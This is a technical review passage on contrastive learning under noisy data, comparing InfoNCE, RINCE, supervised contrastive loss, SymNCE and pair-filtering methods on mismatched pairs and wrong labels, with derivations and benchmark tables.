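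These experiments used clean data, but they bear on the first premise as well as the third. The proof that a linear classifier can overcome wrong labels assumes that each sub-class forms a compact group. Strong uniformity spreads those groups out, so a setting that keeps a prominent background from dominating the embeddings could weaken protection against wrong labels.

*CLEAR* (2026) provides a cleaner test by directly varying the weight on uniformity in a model that classifies particle collisions recorded by the BESIII detector in Beijing. With no weight on uniformity, the embeddings collapsed. Accuracy was highest when alignment and uniformity had equal weight, and fell as the weight on uniformity rose to 2 and 10. Plain InfoNCE still beat the best of these settings by 1.2 to 1.7 points.

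### Spread and noise in the embedding itself

The embeddings of most trained models vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in hundreds of others. In *FANoise*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) added random numbers to 1,000 embeddings, each with 1,536 dimensions, from a model that handles images and text. A direction became indistinguishable from noise when its singular value was below about 0.8 times the noise strength, so the weak directions were lost first. Roughly 600 directions remained distinguishable at a noise strength of 0.3, and roughly 180 at a strength of 1.

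This is an argument for uniformity, because an embedding with evenly spread variance has no weak directions for noise to dominate. It applies only to noise added after the encoder. Noise in the input passes through the encoder along with the signal, so an encoder that amplifies weak directions also amplifies any noise in them.

A little noise in the embeddings can even help training. Li and colleagues calculate that, on average, it effectively gives the negatives more weight. In small-scale runs, the average score on a benchmark of 36 image and text tasks rose from 47.0 without noise to 49.5 at a noise strength of 0.1, stayed near that level up to a strength of 1, and fell to 46.3 at a strength of 5. At full scale, the gain was about one point.

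Spreading embeddings over more dimensions can also reduce accuracy. In *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck*, Thayani (2026) trained small networks to imitate the embeddings of a large one (distillation) and measured spread by effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions an embedding uses. An earlier version of the paper treated higher rank as a sign of healthy embeddings. The revised version adds a linear probe and withdraws that claim.

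| Training of the small network | Effective rank, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Effective rank, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.8 | 72.2 | 54.5 | 40.7 |
| Imitation plus InfoNCE | 40.8 | 54.2 | 88.1 | 37.0 |

To trace the loss on CIFAR-10, Thayani measured how much of the variance in each dimension lay between classes. Adding InfoNCE cut this share from 0.27 to 0.09 in the 16 leading dimensions, and it was only 0.02 in the extra dimensions. The imitation loss had grouped images by class, and the contrastive loss, which does not use class labels, pushed images of the same class apart again.

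Replacing InfoNCE with the supervised contrastive loss avoided the damage on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 71.7 per cent with a rank of only 8. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than InfoNCE, with 28.4 per cent accuracy and a rank of about 22, presumably because a hundred classes need more dimensions. Raising its temperature to 1.0 increased the rank to 32 and the accuracy to 33.9 per cent. So a low rank is harmful when there are many classes to separate, but adding dimensions is also harmful if they contain little information about the classes.

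Thayani also tested the InfoNCE-trained networks on pictures with added random noise. At the highest noise level, the smallest network, with half a million parameters, scored 21.3 per cent, and the largest, with eight million, scored 17.0. A larger network has more capacity to spread embeddings usefully, so it should not do worse if spreading them protected against noise in general. This is weak evidence, because each network was trained only once and only the test pictures had added noise.

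## Mismatched positive pairs: why the standard loss is not robust

Alignment and uniformity are only useful if the two members of a positive pair belong together. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that with badly chosen pairs, an encoder can achieve both perfectly and still leave a classifier no better than guessing. Suppose two cats are paired with two different lorries. An encoder can put one pair at one point of a circle and the other pair at the opposite point, which aligns the pairs perfectly and spreads them as far apart as possible. Each point then holds one cat and one lorry, so no classifier can separate them.

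In real data, usually only some of the pairs are wrong, but InfoNCE gives these pairs more influence than their number suggests.

### How hard InfoNCE pulls on a wrong pair

Call a similarity divided by the temperature a score, and write $s$ for it. Splitting the logarithm in the InfoNCE loss $\mathcal{L}$ into a difference, and differentiating with respect to the positive score $s^+$, gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s^+} = -(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_{i} e^{s_i^-}}$$

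where $p$ is the softmax probability of the positive. The pull that draws the pair together therefore has strength $1-p$, and it is strongest when the positive looks least likely.

Suppose there is one negative, with a score of 0. A positive with a score of 2 has $p = e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88, so the pull is 0.12. A positive with a score of −2 has $p = 0.12$ and a pull of 0.88, which is about seven times as strong. Once training is under way, correct pairs tend to have high scores and wrong pairs low ones. If 40 per cent of the pairs are wrong and score −2, while the rest are right and score 2, the wrong pairs supply 83 per cent of the total pull.

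On clean data this is an advantage, because a low-scoring pair is one the encoder has not yet learned, and concentrating on such pairs speeds up training. Chuang and colleagues call these hard positives. InfoNCE treats a hard positive and a mismatched pair the same way, since both have low scores.

Removing the negatives does not solve the problem. BYOL minimises the squared distance between the embeddings of two views, and for vectors of length 1 the gradient is proportional to the sine of the angle between them. A pair at right angles therefore has a gradient 2.3 times as large as a pair with similarity 0.9. *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) found that wrong pairs dominate training with a supervised loss of this kind. It changes the loss so that correct pairs have larger gradients than wrong ones and account for most of the learning.

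### Losses that cancel wrong labels

Chuang and colleagues connect mismatched pairs to an older theory about wrong labels. They treat contrastive learning as binary classification of pairs, with the label +1 if the two items belong together and −1 if they do not. A mismatched positive pair is then a −1 example wrongly labeled +1.

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, showed which losses can withstand such errors. Write $\ell(s, y)$ for the loss on an example with score $s$ and label $y$. The loss is symmetric if

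$$\ell(s, 1) + \ell(s, -1) = c \quad \text{for every score } s$$

where $c$ is a constant. Let $R$ be a classifier's average loss on correct labels, and suppose that each label is wrong with probability $\eta$. A wrong label turns a loss of $\ell$ into $c - \ell$, so the average loss on the noisy labels is

$$R^{\eta} = (1-\eta)R + \eta(c - R) = (1-2\eta)R + c\eta$$

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, $1-2\eta$ is positive, so the classifier with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on clean labels. Each wrong label cancels the effect of one right label, and the remaining right labels determine which classifier has the lowest loss.

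The proof assumes unlimited data. With $c = 1$ and 40 per cent noise, two classifiers with clean losses of 0.1 and 0.3 have noisy losses of 0.42 and 0.46. The better classifier still has the lower loss, but the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04, so telling the two apart despite sampling error would take roughly 25 times as much data.

If some examples are more likely to be mislabelled than others, the guarantee is weaker. For a non-negative symmetric loss, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the classifier trained on noisy labels has a clean loss of at most

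$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-2\eta_{\max}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the lowest achievable clean loss and $\eta_{\max}$ is the highest error rate for any example. At a maximum of 40 per cent this is $5\epsilon$. The bound grows without limit as the maximum approaches 50 per cent.

The simplest symmetric loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Ghosh and colleagues list smooth losses that are also symmetric, but none of the standard convex losses are. For the logistic loss, a common choice for yes-or-no problems, the losses for the two possible labels sum to 1.39 at a score of 0 and to 4.04 at a score of 4. A wrong label therefore produces a large loss when the model is confident in the correct answer, and training can reduce that loss by fitting the wrong label.

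InfoNCE is not symmetric either. Symmetry would require a pair's pull as a positive to equal its push as a negative with the same score. With one competing candidate at a score of 0, a pair at −2 has a pull of 0.88 as a positive and a push of 0.12 as a negative. (Chuang and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although their published derivation divides by the loss where it should divide by the probability.)

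### RINCE: turning down the pull of unlikely pairs

Chuang and colleagues designed Robust InfoNCE, or RINCE, to meet the symmetry condition:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RINCE}} = -\frac{e^{q s^+}}{q} + \frac{\left(\lambda\left(e^{s^+} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i^-}\right)\right)^q}{q}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of the negatives, and $q$, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of symmetry. As $q$ approaches 0, the loss becomes InfoNCE plus a constant. At $q = 1$ it reduces to

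$$-(1-\lambda)e^{s^+} + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i^-}$$

Each term has the form $-y e^s$, whose values for the two labels always sum to zero.

Differentiating the general formula gives the pull on a positive pair:

$$e^{q s^+}\left(1 - \lambda^q p^{1-q}\right)$$

At $q = 0$ this is $1-p$, as before. At $q = 1$ it is $(1-\lambda)e^{s^+}$, which grows with the score. The table uses the earlier example with $\lambda = 0.01$, the value Chuang and colleagues use for images and video.

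| $q$ | Pull at score −2 | Pull at score 2 | Wrong pairs' share of the pull, if 40% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (InfoNCE) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 2.46 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 7.32 | 1% |

Only the ratio within a row matters, since the learning rate can compensate for a change in overall size. Even $q = 0.1$ cuts the wrong pairs' share nearly in half.

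However, RINCE also learns less from hard but correct pairs. A crop of a dog's head and a crop of the same dog's tail may score −2 early in training. At $q = 1$, they pull on the encoder a fiftieth as strongly as a pair it already matches well. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend values between 0.1 and 0.5. For video, they start at 0.01 and raise $q$ steadily to 0.4, so that the encoder learns from hard pairs first and discounts them later, when a low score is better evidence of a mismatch.

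The guarantee for RINCE is weaker than the one for a non-negative symmetric loss, because $-y e^s$ can be negative. If $B$ is the largest possible value of $e^s$, the bound becomes

$$\frac{\epsilon + 2\eta_{\max} B}{1 - 2\eta_{\max}}$$

or $5\epsilon + 4B$ at 40 per cent noise. This bound has no force in practice. If at most half of the pairs are positive, $\epsilon$ cannot be lower than $-B/2$, so the bound is at least $1.5B$, and no encoder can have a loss above $B$ in any case.

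A better argument applies when the wrong partners are random. Let $M$ be the average of $e^s$ over truly related pairs and $N$ its average over random pairs. If a share $\eta$ of the positives are random pairs, the average of $e^s$ over the positives is $(1-\eta)M + \eta N$. Setting $\lambda = 1/(K+1)$, where $K$ is the number of negatives, makes the two terms of the $q = 1$ loss equally heavy, and the expected loss becomes

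$$-(1-\lambda)(1-\eta)(M - N)$$

Noise multiplies the loss by $1-\eta$ and leaves the best encoder unchanged. *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise* (2025) argues that RINCE does not fit the symmetric-loss theory that inspired it, because that theory covers losses that compare a prediction with a label. It also arrives at the same $\lambda$ for wrong class labels. With 1,000 negatives, this $\lambda$ is about 0.001, a tenth of the value in the experiments. But in an ablation on CIFAR-10, accuracy changed by little more than a point as $\lambda$ varied from 0.01 to 0.4.

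Chuang and colleagues give a second explanation, in terms of what each loss estimates. Minimising InfoNCE raises a lower bound on the mutual information between two views, a measure of dependence that can respond strongly to tiny differences. Minimising the fully symmetric RINCE instead raises a lower bound on the Wasserstein dependency measure, which is how far the distribution of true pairs must be moved to match that of random pairs. This measure depends on distances between embeddings, so a few stray pairs change it only slightly. If a share $\eta$ of the positives are random, the bound shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta$ but remains valid. This makes RINCE's tolerance of noise plausible, but a valid bound does not prove that the resulting features are good.

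### Tests on images and video

To create bad pairs on CIFAR-10, Chuang and colleagues added a random crop to SimCLR's augmentations. With a probability equal to the noise rate, this step cuts out a fifth of the picture's area and enlarges the cutout. SimCLR augments each view separately, so at a noise rate of 0.4 only 36 per cent of pairs have no extra crop in either view. The team trained a ResNet-50 for 500 epochs and measured accuracy with a linear probe.

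| Noise rate | Pairs with no extra crop | InfoNCE (%) | RINCE, $q = 0.5$ (%) | RINCE, $q = 1$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 91.1 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 89.3 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| 0.4 | 36% | 87.3 | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| 0.6 | 16% | 84.5 | 86.6 | 86.3 |
| 0.8 | 4% | 80.6 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.7 |

At a noise rate of 0.4, InfoNCE's accuracy falls from 91.14 to 87.33 per cent, while RINCE with $q = 1$ reaches 89.01, recovering a little under half of the lost accuracy. RINCE's lead never exceeds about two points, even at high noise rates, where few good pairs are left to favour. On clean data the fully symmetric version is slightly worse than InfoNCE, which is consistent with the expected harm from neglecting hard positives. Differences of half a point deserve little weight, because RINCE reaches 89.65 per cent at a noise rate of 0.4 in the ablation on $\lambda$,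 higher than any of its results at that rate in the main experiment.

RINCE's advantage is larger when the wrong pairs come from wrong class labels, but that test concerns the supervised contrastive loss. On ImageNet, with ordinary augmentations and no added noise, replacing InfoNCE with RINCE raised SimCLR's accuracy from 69.3 to 70.0 per cent and MoCo v3's from 73.8 to 74.2. The 69.3 is the published SimCLR score, but the version Chuang and colleagues built on reached 68.9, so the gain over their baseline is 1.1 points. On four graph datasets, including molecules and social networks, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 points.

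Mismatches arise more naturally in video, where a positive pair is a clip and its soundtrack, and the soundtrack may be background music or a narrator recorded in a studio. After pretraining on Kinetics400, a collection of human action clips, the InfoNCE model scored 57.8 per cent on HMDB-51, a smaller action-recognition dataset, and the RINCE model scored 61.6 per cent. On UCF-101, another action-recognition dataset, they scored 88.6 and 88.8 per cent respectively.

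Chuang and colleagues then pretrained on samples of ACAV100M, a less curated video collection, and tested on UCF-101.

| Training videos | InfoNCE, 150 epochs (%) | InfoNCE, 200 epochs (%) | RINCE, 150 epochs (%) | RINCE, 200 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 |
| 50,000 | 76.1 | 76.2 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| 100,000 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 79.1 | 79.4 |
| 200,000 | 80.1 | 79.9 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
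| 500,000 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.8 |

The RINCE paper reports that InfoNCE levels off and then declines after epoch 150 while RINCE keeps improving, and it attributes this to InfoNCE overfitting the wrong pairs. The decline is tiny. With 200,000 videos, InfoNCE loses 0.16 points between epochs 150 and 200 while RINCE gains 0.11, and with 500,000 videos InfoNCE is still improving. RINCE's lead at 200 epochs is more convincing. It ranges from 0.4 to 2.4 points across the five sample sizes and is smallest on the largest sample. Going from 200,000 to 500,000 videos improved InfoNCE by 3.4 points, more than switching to RINCE did at any size.

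An independent comparison by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem*, gives more modest results. They trained models with each loss under standard and extreme augmentations, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Dataset and augmentation | InfoNCE (%) | RINCE (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.01 | 93.27 | +1.26 |
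| CIFAR-10, extreme | 82.03 | 82.60 | +0.57 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 71.09 | 71.63 | +0.54 |
| CIFAR-100, extreme | 62.54 | 63.55 | +1.01 |
| ImageNet-100, standard | 73.01 | 71.91 | −1.10 |

If RINCE mainly protected against bad pairs, its lead over InfoNCE should grow under extreme augmentation. The lead grew on CIFAR-100 but shrank on CIFAR-10, where extreme augmentation lowered InfoNCE's score by ten points and RINCE recovered about half a point of that. RINCE also scored below plain SimCLR in the earlier test with noisy pixels, where the two views did belong together.

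Chen and colleagues propose an alternative based on optimal transport, which finds the best overall matching between two sets of items. InfoNCE can be written as one step of this matching, with the requirement that every first view be fully matched to the second views. Their method relaxes this requirement, so a view without a good match can remain partly unmatched. It scored 83.18 per cent on CIFAR-10 with extreme augmentation, 1.15 points above InfoNCE. With standard augmentation its lead was 1.49 points, so this gain is not specific to noisy views either.

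### Other ways to discount wrong pairs

Some newer methods keep InfoNCE and add a term that is less sensitive to unlikely pairs. *Intra-Modal Neighbors Never Lie* (2026), a method for image-text data, adds reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the prediction and the target. This term's pull is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so in the running example, pairs with scores of −2 and 2 pull equally hard. The method then treats pairs with a small loss as probably correct and the rest as suspect.

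Another approach gives the encoder several candidate positives and requires only one of them to match. *Contrastive Learning under Noisy Temporal Self-Supervision for Colonoscopy Videos* (2026) groups video sequences that probably show the same thing into a bag. Its loss uses a smooth version of the maximum, so the best-matching candidate gets most of the pull. With two candidates at scores of −2 and 2, the second gets about 98 per cent of it. This avoids penalising the encoder for a single stray sequence, but the bag must contain at least one correct match. Like RINCE, the loss also favours candidates that the encoder already scores as similar, so it may neglect the unfamiliar views from which the encoder could learn most.

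### How much harm wrong pairs do

At a noise rate of 0.4, InfoNCE lost 3.8 points in the CIFAR-10 test, which raised its error rate by 43 per cent, from 8.9 to 12.7. The drop looks modest given that two thirds of the pairs contain a damaged view, but the damage in this test is mild. Two small crops still come from the same photograph and may share colour or texture, and an encoder trained only on such crops reaches 71 per cent. Augmentation also draws new crops in every epoch, so the network cannot memorise a bad pair, whereas a wrong soundtrack stays with its video throughout training.

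Even with entirely unrelated partners, random mismatches can do less harm than the strength of their pull suggests. Let $r$ be how many times more often two items occur as a pair than they would by chance. With unlimited data and a flexible enough encoder, the score that minimises InfoNCE is $\log r$, plus a term that depends only on the anchor. If a share $\eta$ of the positives have random partners, the ideal score becomes

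$$\log\left((1-\eta)r + \eta\right)$$

This still increases with $r$, so the encoder ranks all pairs in the same order as before. At $\eta = 0.4$, the ideal score of a strongly related pair ($r = 100$) falls only from 4.6 to 4.1, while that of a very unlikely pair ($r = 0.01$) rises from −4.6 to −0.9. Individual wrong pairs produce large gradients, but these point in scattered directions and largely cancel. The scores lose contrast mainly among unrelated items.

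InfoNCE is therefore robust to random mismatches in the sense that its performance falls slowly, but this happens more because of averaging than because the loss can resist wrong pairs. It lacks the protection of a symmetric loss, and averaging fails when the errors are systematic, as in the example with cats and lorries.

The effect of the same noise rate can also vary greatly between datasets. *Learning to Retrieve with Weakened Labels* (2025) trained encoders to match questions with passages when some of the labels marking the relevant passage were wrong. It measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the right passage. With ordinary cross-entropy, the score on MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions, fell from 0.888 with clean labels to 0.577 at 10 per cent noise and 0.153 at 40 per cent. On LCQuAD, another question set, it fell only from 0.918 to 0.782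 at 40 per cent.

The robust losses did better on MS MARCO, but not all of them kept scoring well as noise increased. Generalised cross-entropy, which gives less weight to unlikely examples much as RINCE does, dropped from a score of 0.892 at 10 per cent noise to 0.546 at 40 per cent. The best loss in the comparison still scored 0.882 at 40 per cent.

The worst case is an adversary who chooses which examples to corrupt. *Contrastive Learning with Nasty Noise* (2025) studies a learner that works out the distances between $N$ items from comparisons, a share $\eta$ of which the adversary controls. For arbitrary distances, bringing the error rate down to $2\eta + \Delta$ requires a number of comparisons of at least order

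$$\frac{\eta}{\Delta^2} + \frac{N^2}{\Delta}$$

When 5 per cent of the comparisons are corrupted, the target error rate is 10 per cent plus the margin $\Delta$. Halving the margin quadruples the first term.

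## Wrong labels inside the loss: supervised contrastive learning

The mismatched pairs in the previous section came from extreme crops and wrong soundtracks. Class labels offer another way to form pairs, since any two photographs labelled "cat" can serve as a positive pair. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues introduced this idea in 2020 as the supervised contrastive loss, or SupCon. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of item $i$, and let $P(i)$ be the set of other items in the batch that carry the same label. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) writes the loss for anchor $i$ as

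$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \ne i} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

This is InfoNCE averaged over all the positives. *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning* splits it into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{z_i \cdot \bar z_i}{\tau} + \log \sum_{a \ne i} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the average embedding of the items in $P(i)$, called the centroid. The first part pulls the anchor towards the centroid, and the second pushes it away from everything in the batch.

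With correct labels this works well. On clean CIFAR-100, the same paper reports 68.9 per cent accuracy for SupCon, 64.7 for cross-entropy and 55.1 for SimCLR. With wrong labels, the centroid includes items from other classes, so label errors affect the encoder, which they can't do when it is trained without labels.

### One wrong label, many wrong pairs

Suppose there are $C$ equally common classes, and symmetric noise replaces a share $\gamma$ of the labels with a different class. Two items with the same label truly share a class if both labels are right, or if both are wrong and the items come from the same other class. The probability of this is

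$$(1-\gamma)^2 + \frac{\gamma^2}{C-1}$$

With ten classes and 40 per cent noise, this is 0.36 + 0.16/9, or 0.378, so only about 38 per cent of the pairs are right even though 60 per cent of the labels are. At 80 per cent noise, about 11 per cent of the pairs are right, barely more than the 10 per cent that random pairing would give.

*An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise* works out what this does to the loss. Let $R$ be the average loss when positives truly share the anchor's class, and $\Delta R$ the average loss when they are random items from the whole dataset. The average loss under noisy labels is then

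$$\widetilde{R} = w R + (1-w)\,\Delta R, \qquad w = \left(1 - \frac{C\gamma}{C-1}\right)^2$$

The expression in brackets is the right label's lead over each wrong one. At 80 per cent noise with ten classes, the right label has a share of 20 per cent and each wrong one 8.9 per cent, so the lead is 0.11. The useful part of an ordinary classification loss is proportional to this lead. For SupCon it is proportional to the square of the lead, because both members of a pair need an informative label. SupCon's weight on true pairs is 31 per cent at 40 per cent noise and only 1.2 per cent at 80 per cent noise. The noise does not affect the negatives, because in this analysis they come from the whole dataset regardless of label.

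### When labels do more harm than good

The same paper compared SupCon with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under symmetric noise. SupCon was better at low noise rates, but its accuracy dropped steeply as the rate rose. According to the paper, this agrees with the earlier findings of *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which analysed joint training with supervised and unsupervised contrastive losses.

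*Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning* shows the level of label noise at which the two methods' accuracies cross on STL-10. The columns give the probability that a label is corrupted, and the cells give accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.1 | 56.2 | 49.7 | 41.0 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| SupCon | 77.7 | 67.4 | 62.9 | 51.6 | 50.4 | 28.9 |
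| SimCLR | 64.5 | 59.8 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 52.8 |

SupCon leads SimCLR by 13 points on clean labels but trails it by 24 at a noise probability of 0.6. SimCLR overtakes SupCon between 0.3 and 0.4, about where wrong pairs begin to outnumber right ones. The exact crossing point is uncertain because SupCon loses 1 point between 0.4 and 0.5 and 21 points between 0.5 and 0.6, which suggests large variation between runs. SimCLR also declines as noise increases, presumably because of the classifier on top.

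### Cancelling the effect of random pairs

The formula for $\widetilde{R}$ suggests making $\Delta R$ the same for every encoder. $\Delta R$ then cannot influence which encoder is best, so minimising the noisy loss also minimises the clean one. With ten classes, this result holds for any noise rate below 90 per cent. The condition resembles the one for symmetric losses, but it concerns the choice of partner instead of label.

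InfoNCE does not meet it. With many positives and negatives, and leaving out the temperature, its $\Delta R$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\left[f(x)^\top f(x')\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\log \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[e^{f(x)^\top f(x')}\right]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent items. If all embeddings lie on one point, this is 0. If half of the other items have similarity 1 to the anchor and half have similarity −1, it is 0.43. The extra term thus rewards an encoder for bringing all its embeddings together, and at 40 per cent noise it has 69 per cent of the weight. Failing the condition does not prove that noise changes the best encoder, however. The condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, and under random mismatches an ideal encoder still ranks pairs in the right order.

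The proposed fix, SymNCE, adds a second loss called RevNCE. For an anchor with $M$ positives and $K$ negatives, RevNCE is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x)^\top f(x_k^-) - \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{f(x)^\top f(x_m^+)}\right)$$

When the positives are random items, they come from the same population as the negatives, so the average of this expression is the InfoNCE term above with its signs reversed, and the two cancel. Subtracting InfoNCE itself would also cancel the term but leave nothing to learn from. RevNCE still pulls true positives closer and pushes negatives away. It pulls hardest on the positives most similar to the anchor, which are the most likely to be correct, much as the colonoscopy method does with its bags of candidates.

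The main benchmark uses a ResNet-18. For the contrastive losses, a linear classifier then learns from the same noisy labels, so the scores reflect damage to both the encoder and the classifier. SCE (symmetric cross-entropy) is a classification loss designed to tolerate wrong labels.

| Dataset and loss | Clean | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 92.9 | 85.2 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 41.4 | 82.1 |
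| CIFAR-10, SCE | 93.0 | 89.5 | 83.6 | 77.6 | 55.6 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10, SupCon | 93.1 | 87.1 | 80.5 | 61.8 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-10, RINCE | 86.2 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 80.7 | 80.3 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-10, SymNCE | 93.1 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 80.9 | 60.7 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 64.4 | 47.2 | 37.3 | 27.3 | 15.1 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-100, SCE | 66.8 | 60.3 | 52.8 | 39.2 | 20.3 | 40.5 |
| CIFAR-100, SupCon | 68.1 | 61.2 | 53.0 | 38.7 | 25.4 | 55.3 |
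| CIFAR-100, RINCE | 44.4 | 44.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 32.7 |
| CIFAR-100, SymNCE | 70.3 | 64.6 | 55.7 | 43.4 | 39.1 | 56.5 |

SymNCE has the best score in every column except 80 per cent noise on CIFAR-10, where RINCE beats it by almost 20 points. RINCE's scores hardly change as noise rises, but on clean CIFAR-100 it is 24 points behind SupCon. Although SupCon has no guarantee, it beats cross-entropy, the usual alternative, everywhere except at 60 per cent noise on CIFAR-10.

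In practice, SymNCE gives its RevNCE term a weight between 0 and 1, and the cancellation is exact only at 1. On CIFAR-100 the best weight was 0.2 with clean labels and 1 in most of the noisy settings, but users seldom know the noise rate in advance. SymNCE also did worse than SupCon on STL-10 up to a noise probability of 0.5. With clean labels it scored 44.3 per cent, 33 points below SupCon.

Chuang and colleagues designed RINCE for mismatched views, but they also tested it with wrong labels. They trained on CIFAR-10 with asymmetric label noise and chose pairs by label. InfoNCE's accuracy fell from 93.38 per cent on clean labels to 87.11 per cent at a noise rate of 0.8, while the fully symmetric RINCE ($q = 1$) reached 91.59 per cent at that rate. The noise rate overstates how many labels are wrong, because each label flips with a probability of half the rate, or 0.4.

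SupCon's 87.3 per cent at 40 per cent asymmetric noise in the SymNCE benchmark is almost identical to Chuang and colleagues' InfoNCE result, so the damage from noise was similar in both experiments. The results for RINCE differ, however. It scored 3 points below SupCon in the SymNCE benchmark and 4.5 points above it in Chuang and colleagues' test. The experiments differ in the network, the value of $q$ and the temperature, among other settings. At the benchmark's temperature of 0.1, scores range from −10 to 10 instead of −2 to 2, so RINCE underweights hard but correct pairs much more severely.

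### Keeping doubtful pairs out

Another approach is to choose pairs using the classifier's current predictions instead of the labels. *On Learning Contrastive Representations for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier with cross-entropy and adds a contrastive term. Two images with predicted class probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ form a pair only if $p_i \cdot p_j$ exceeds a threshold. For example, two images with cat probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the remaining probability on dog, score 0.74, while images at 0.9 and 0.2 score 0.26. The method relies on the tendency of networks to fit correctly labelled examples first, which makes early predictions more reliable than the labels.

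The filter is not enough by itself. Once the classifier begins to fit wrong labels, wrong pairs pass the threshold, and they pull harder than correct pairs that are already close. Yi and colleagues therefore replaced the usual term, minus the similarity $s$, with $\log(1-s)$. Ignoring the small extra network that their method places on one side of each pair, the pull changes from

$$\sqrt{1-s^2} \quad \text{to} \quad \sqrt{\frac{1+s}{1-s}}$$

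The first loss is the same as BYOL's, so a wrong pair at similarity 0 produces a gradient 2.3 times as large as a correct pair at 0.9. With the second loss, at the same similarities, the correct pair's gradient is 4.4 times as large as the wrong pair's. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise.

| Training | Clean | 20% | 40% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 94.0 | 88.5 | 82.7 | 59.3 | 39.4 |
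| With filtered pairs, usual term | 93.6 | 86.1 | 82.3 | 54.8 | 41.0 |
| With filtered pairs, new term | 94.3 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 83.7 | 81.7 |

Training on filtered pairs with the usual contrastive term gave slightly worse results than using no contrastive term, except at 90 per cent noise. The filter still matters, since setting its threshold to zero lowered accuracy by about 20 points at 60 per cent noise. On Clothing1M, which has natural label errors, the full method reached 72.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.9 for cross-entropy, a far smaller gain.

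Cross-entropy scored 59.3 per cent at 80 per cent noise here but 41.4 in the SymNCE benchmark, although both used a type of ResNet-18. On Clothing1M, SymNCE scored 65.2 per cent and its cross-entropy baseline 53.5, both well below the 70.9 that Yi and colleagues got from cross-entropy. Both Clothing1M experiments started from ImageNet weights and used samples of about 20,000 images. The training recipe evidently matters as much as the loss, so a gain over the baseline in one paper may not appear in another.

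Yi and colleagues also explain why correct pairs help. Two cat photographs share the evidence for "cat", such as the face. If both carry the wrong label "dog", a network has to fit that label using other features of each photograph, perhaps window bars in one and a floor in the other. Pulling the two embeddings together keeps the shared evidence and discards the features that differ, which makes it hard for a classifier trained on the embeddings to memorise wrong labels. Their proof assumes that the pairs are correct and that the features used to fit the wrong labels differ between photographs. If most mislabelled cats were standing on grass, alignment would keep the grass as well as the face.

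Other methods, such as DivideMix and UNICON, first sort the training examples into clean and noisy. According to *Holistic Reliability Propagation*, the UNICON paper identified a problem with the common practice of treating examples with a small loss as clean, which favours easy classes and unbalances the embeddings. UNICON instead selects its clean examples evenly across classes.

Other losses keep every labelled item but compute the centroid differently. The median variant in *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning*, which did best among the contrastive losses in the pixel-noise test, takes the median of each coordinate instead of the average. If five items have the values 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and −0.6 in some coordinate, and the last two are mislabelled, the average is 0.3 and the median is 0.8. Two other variants weight each item by how likely it is to belong to the class, estimated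 from its neighbours' labels.

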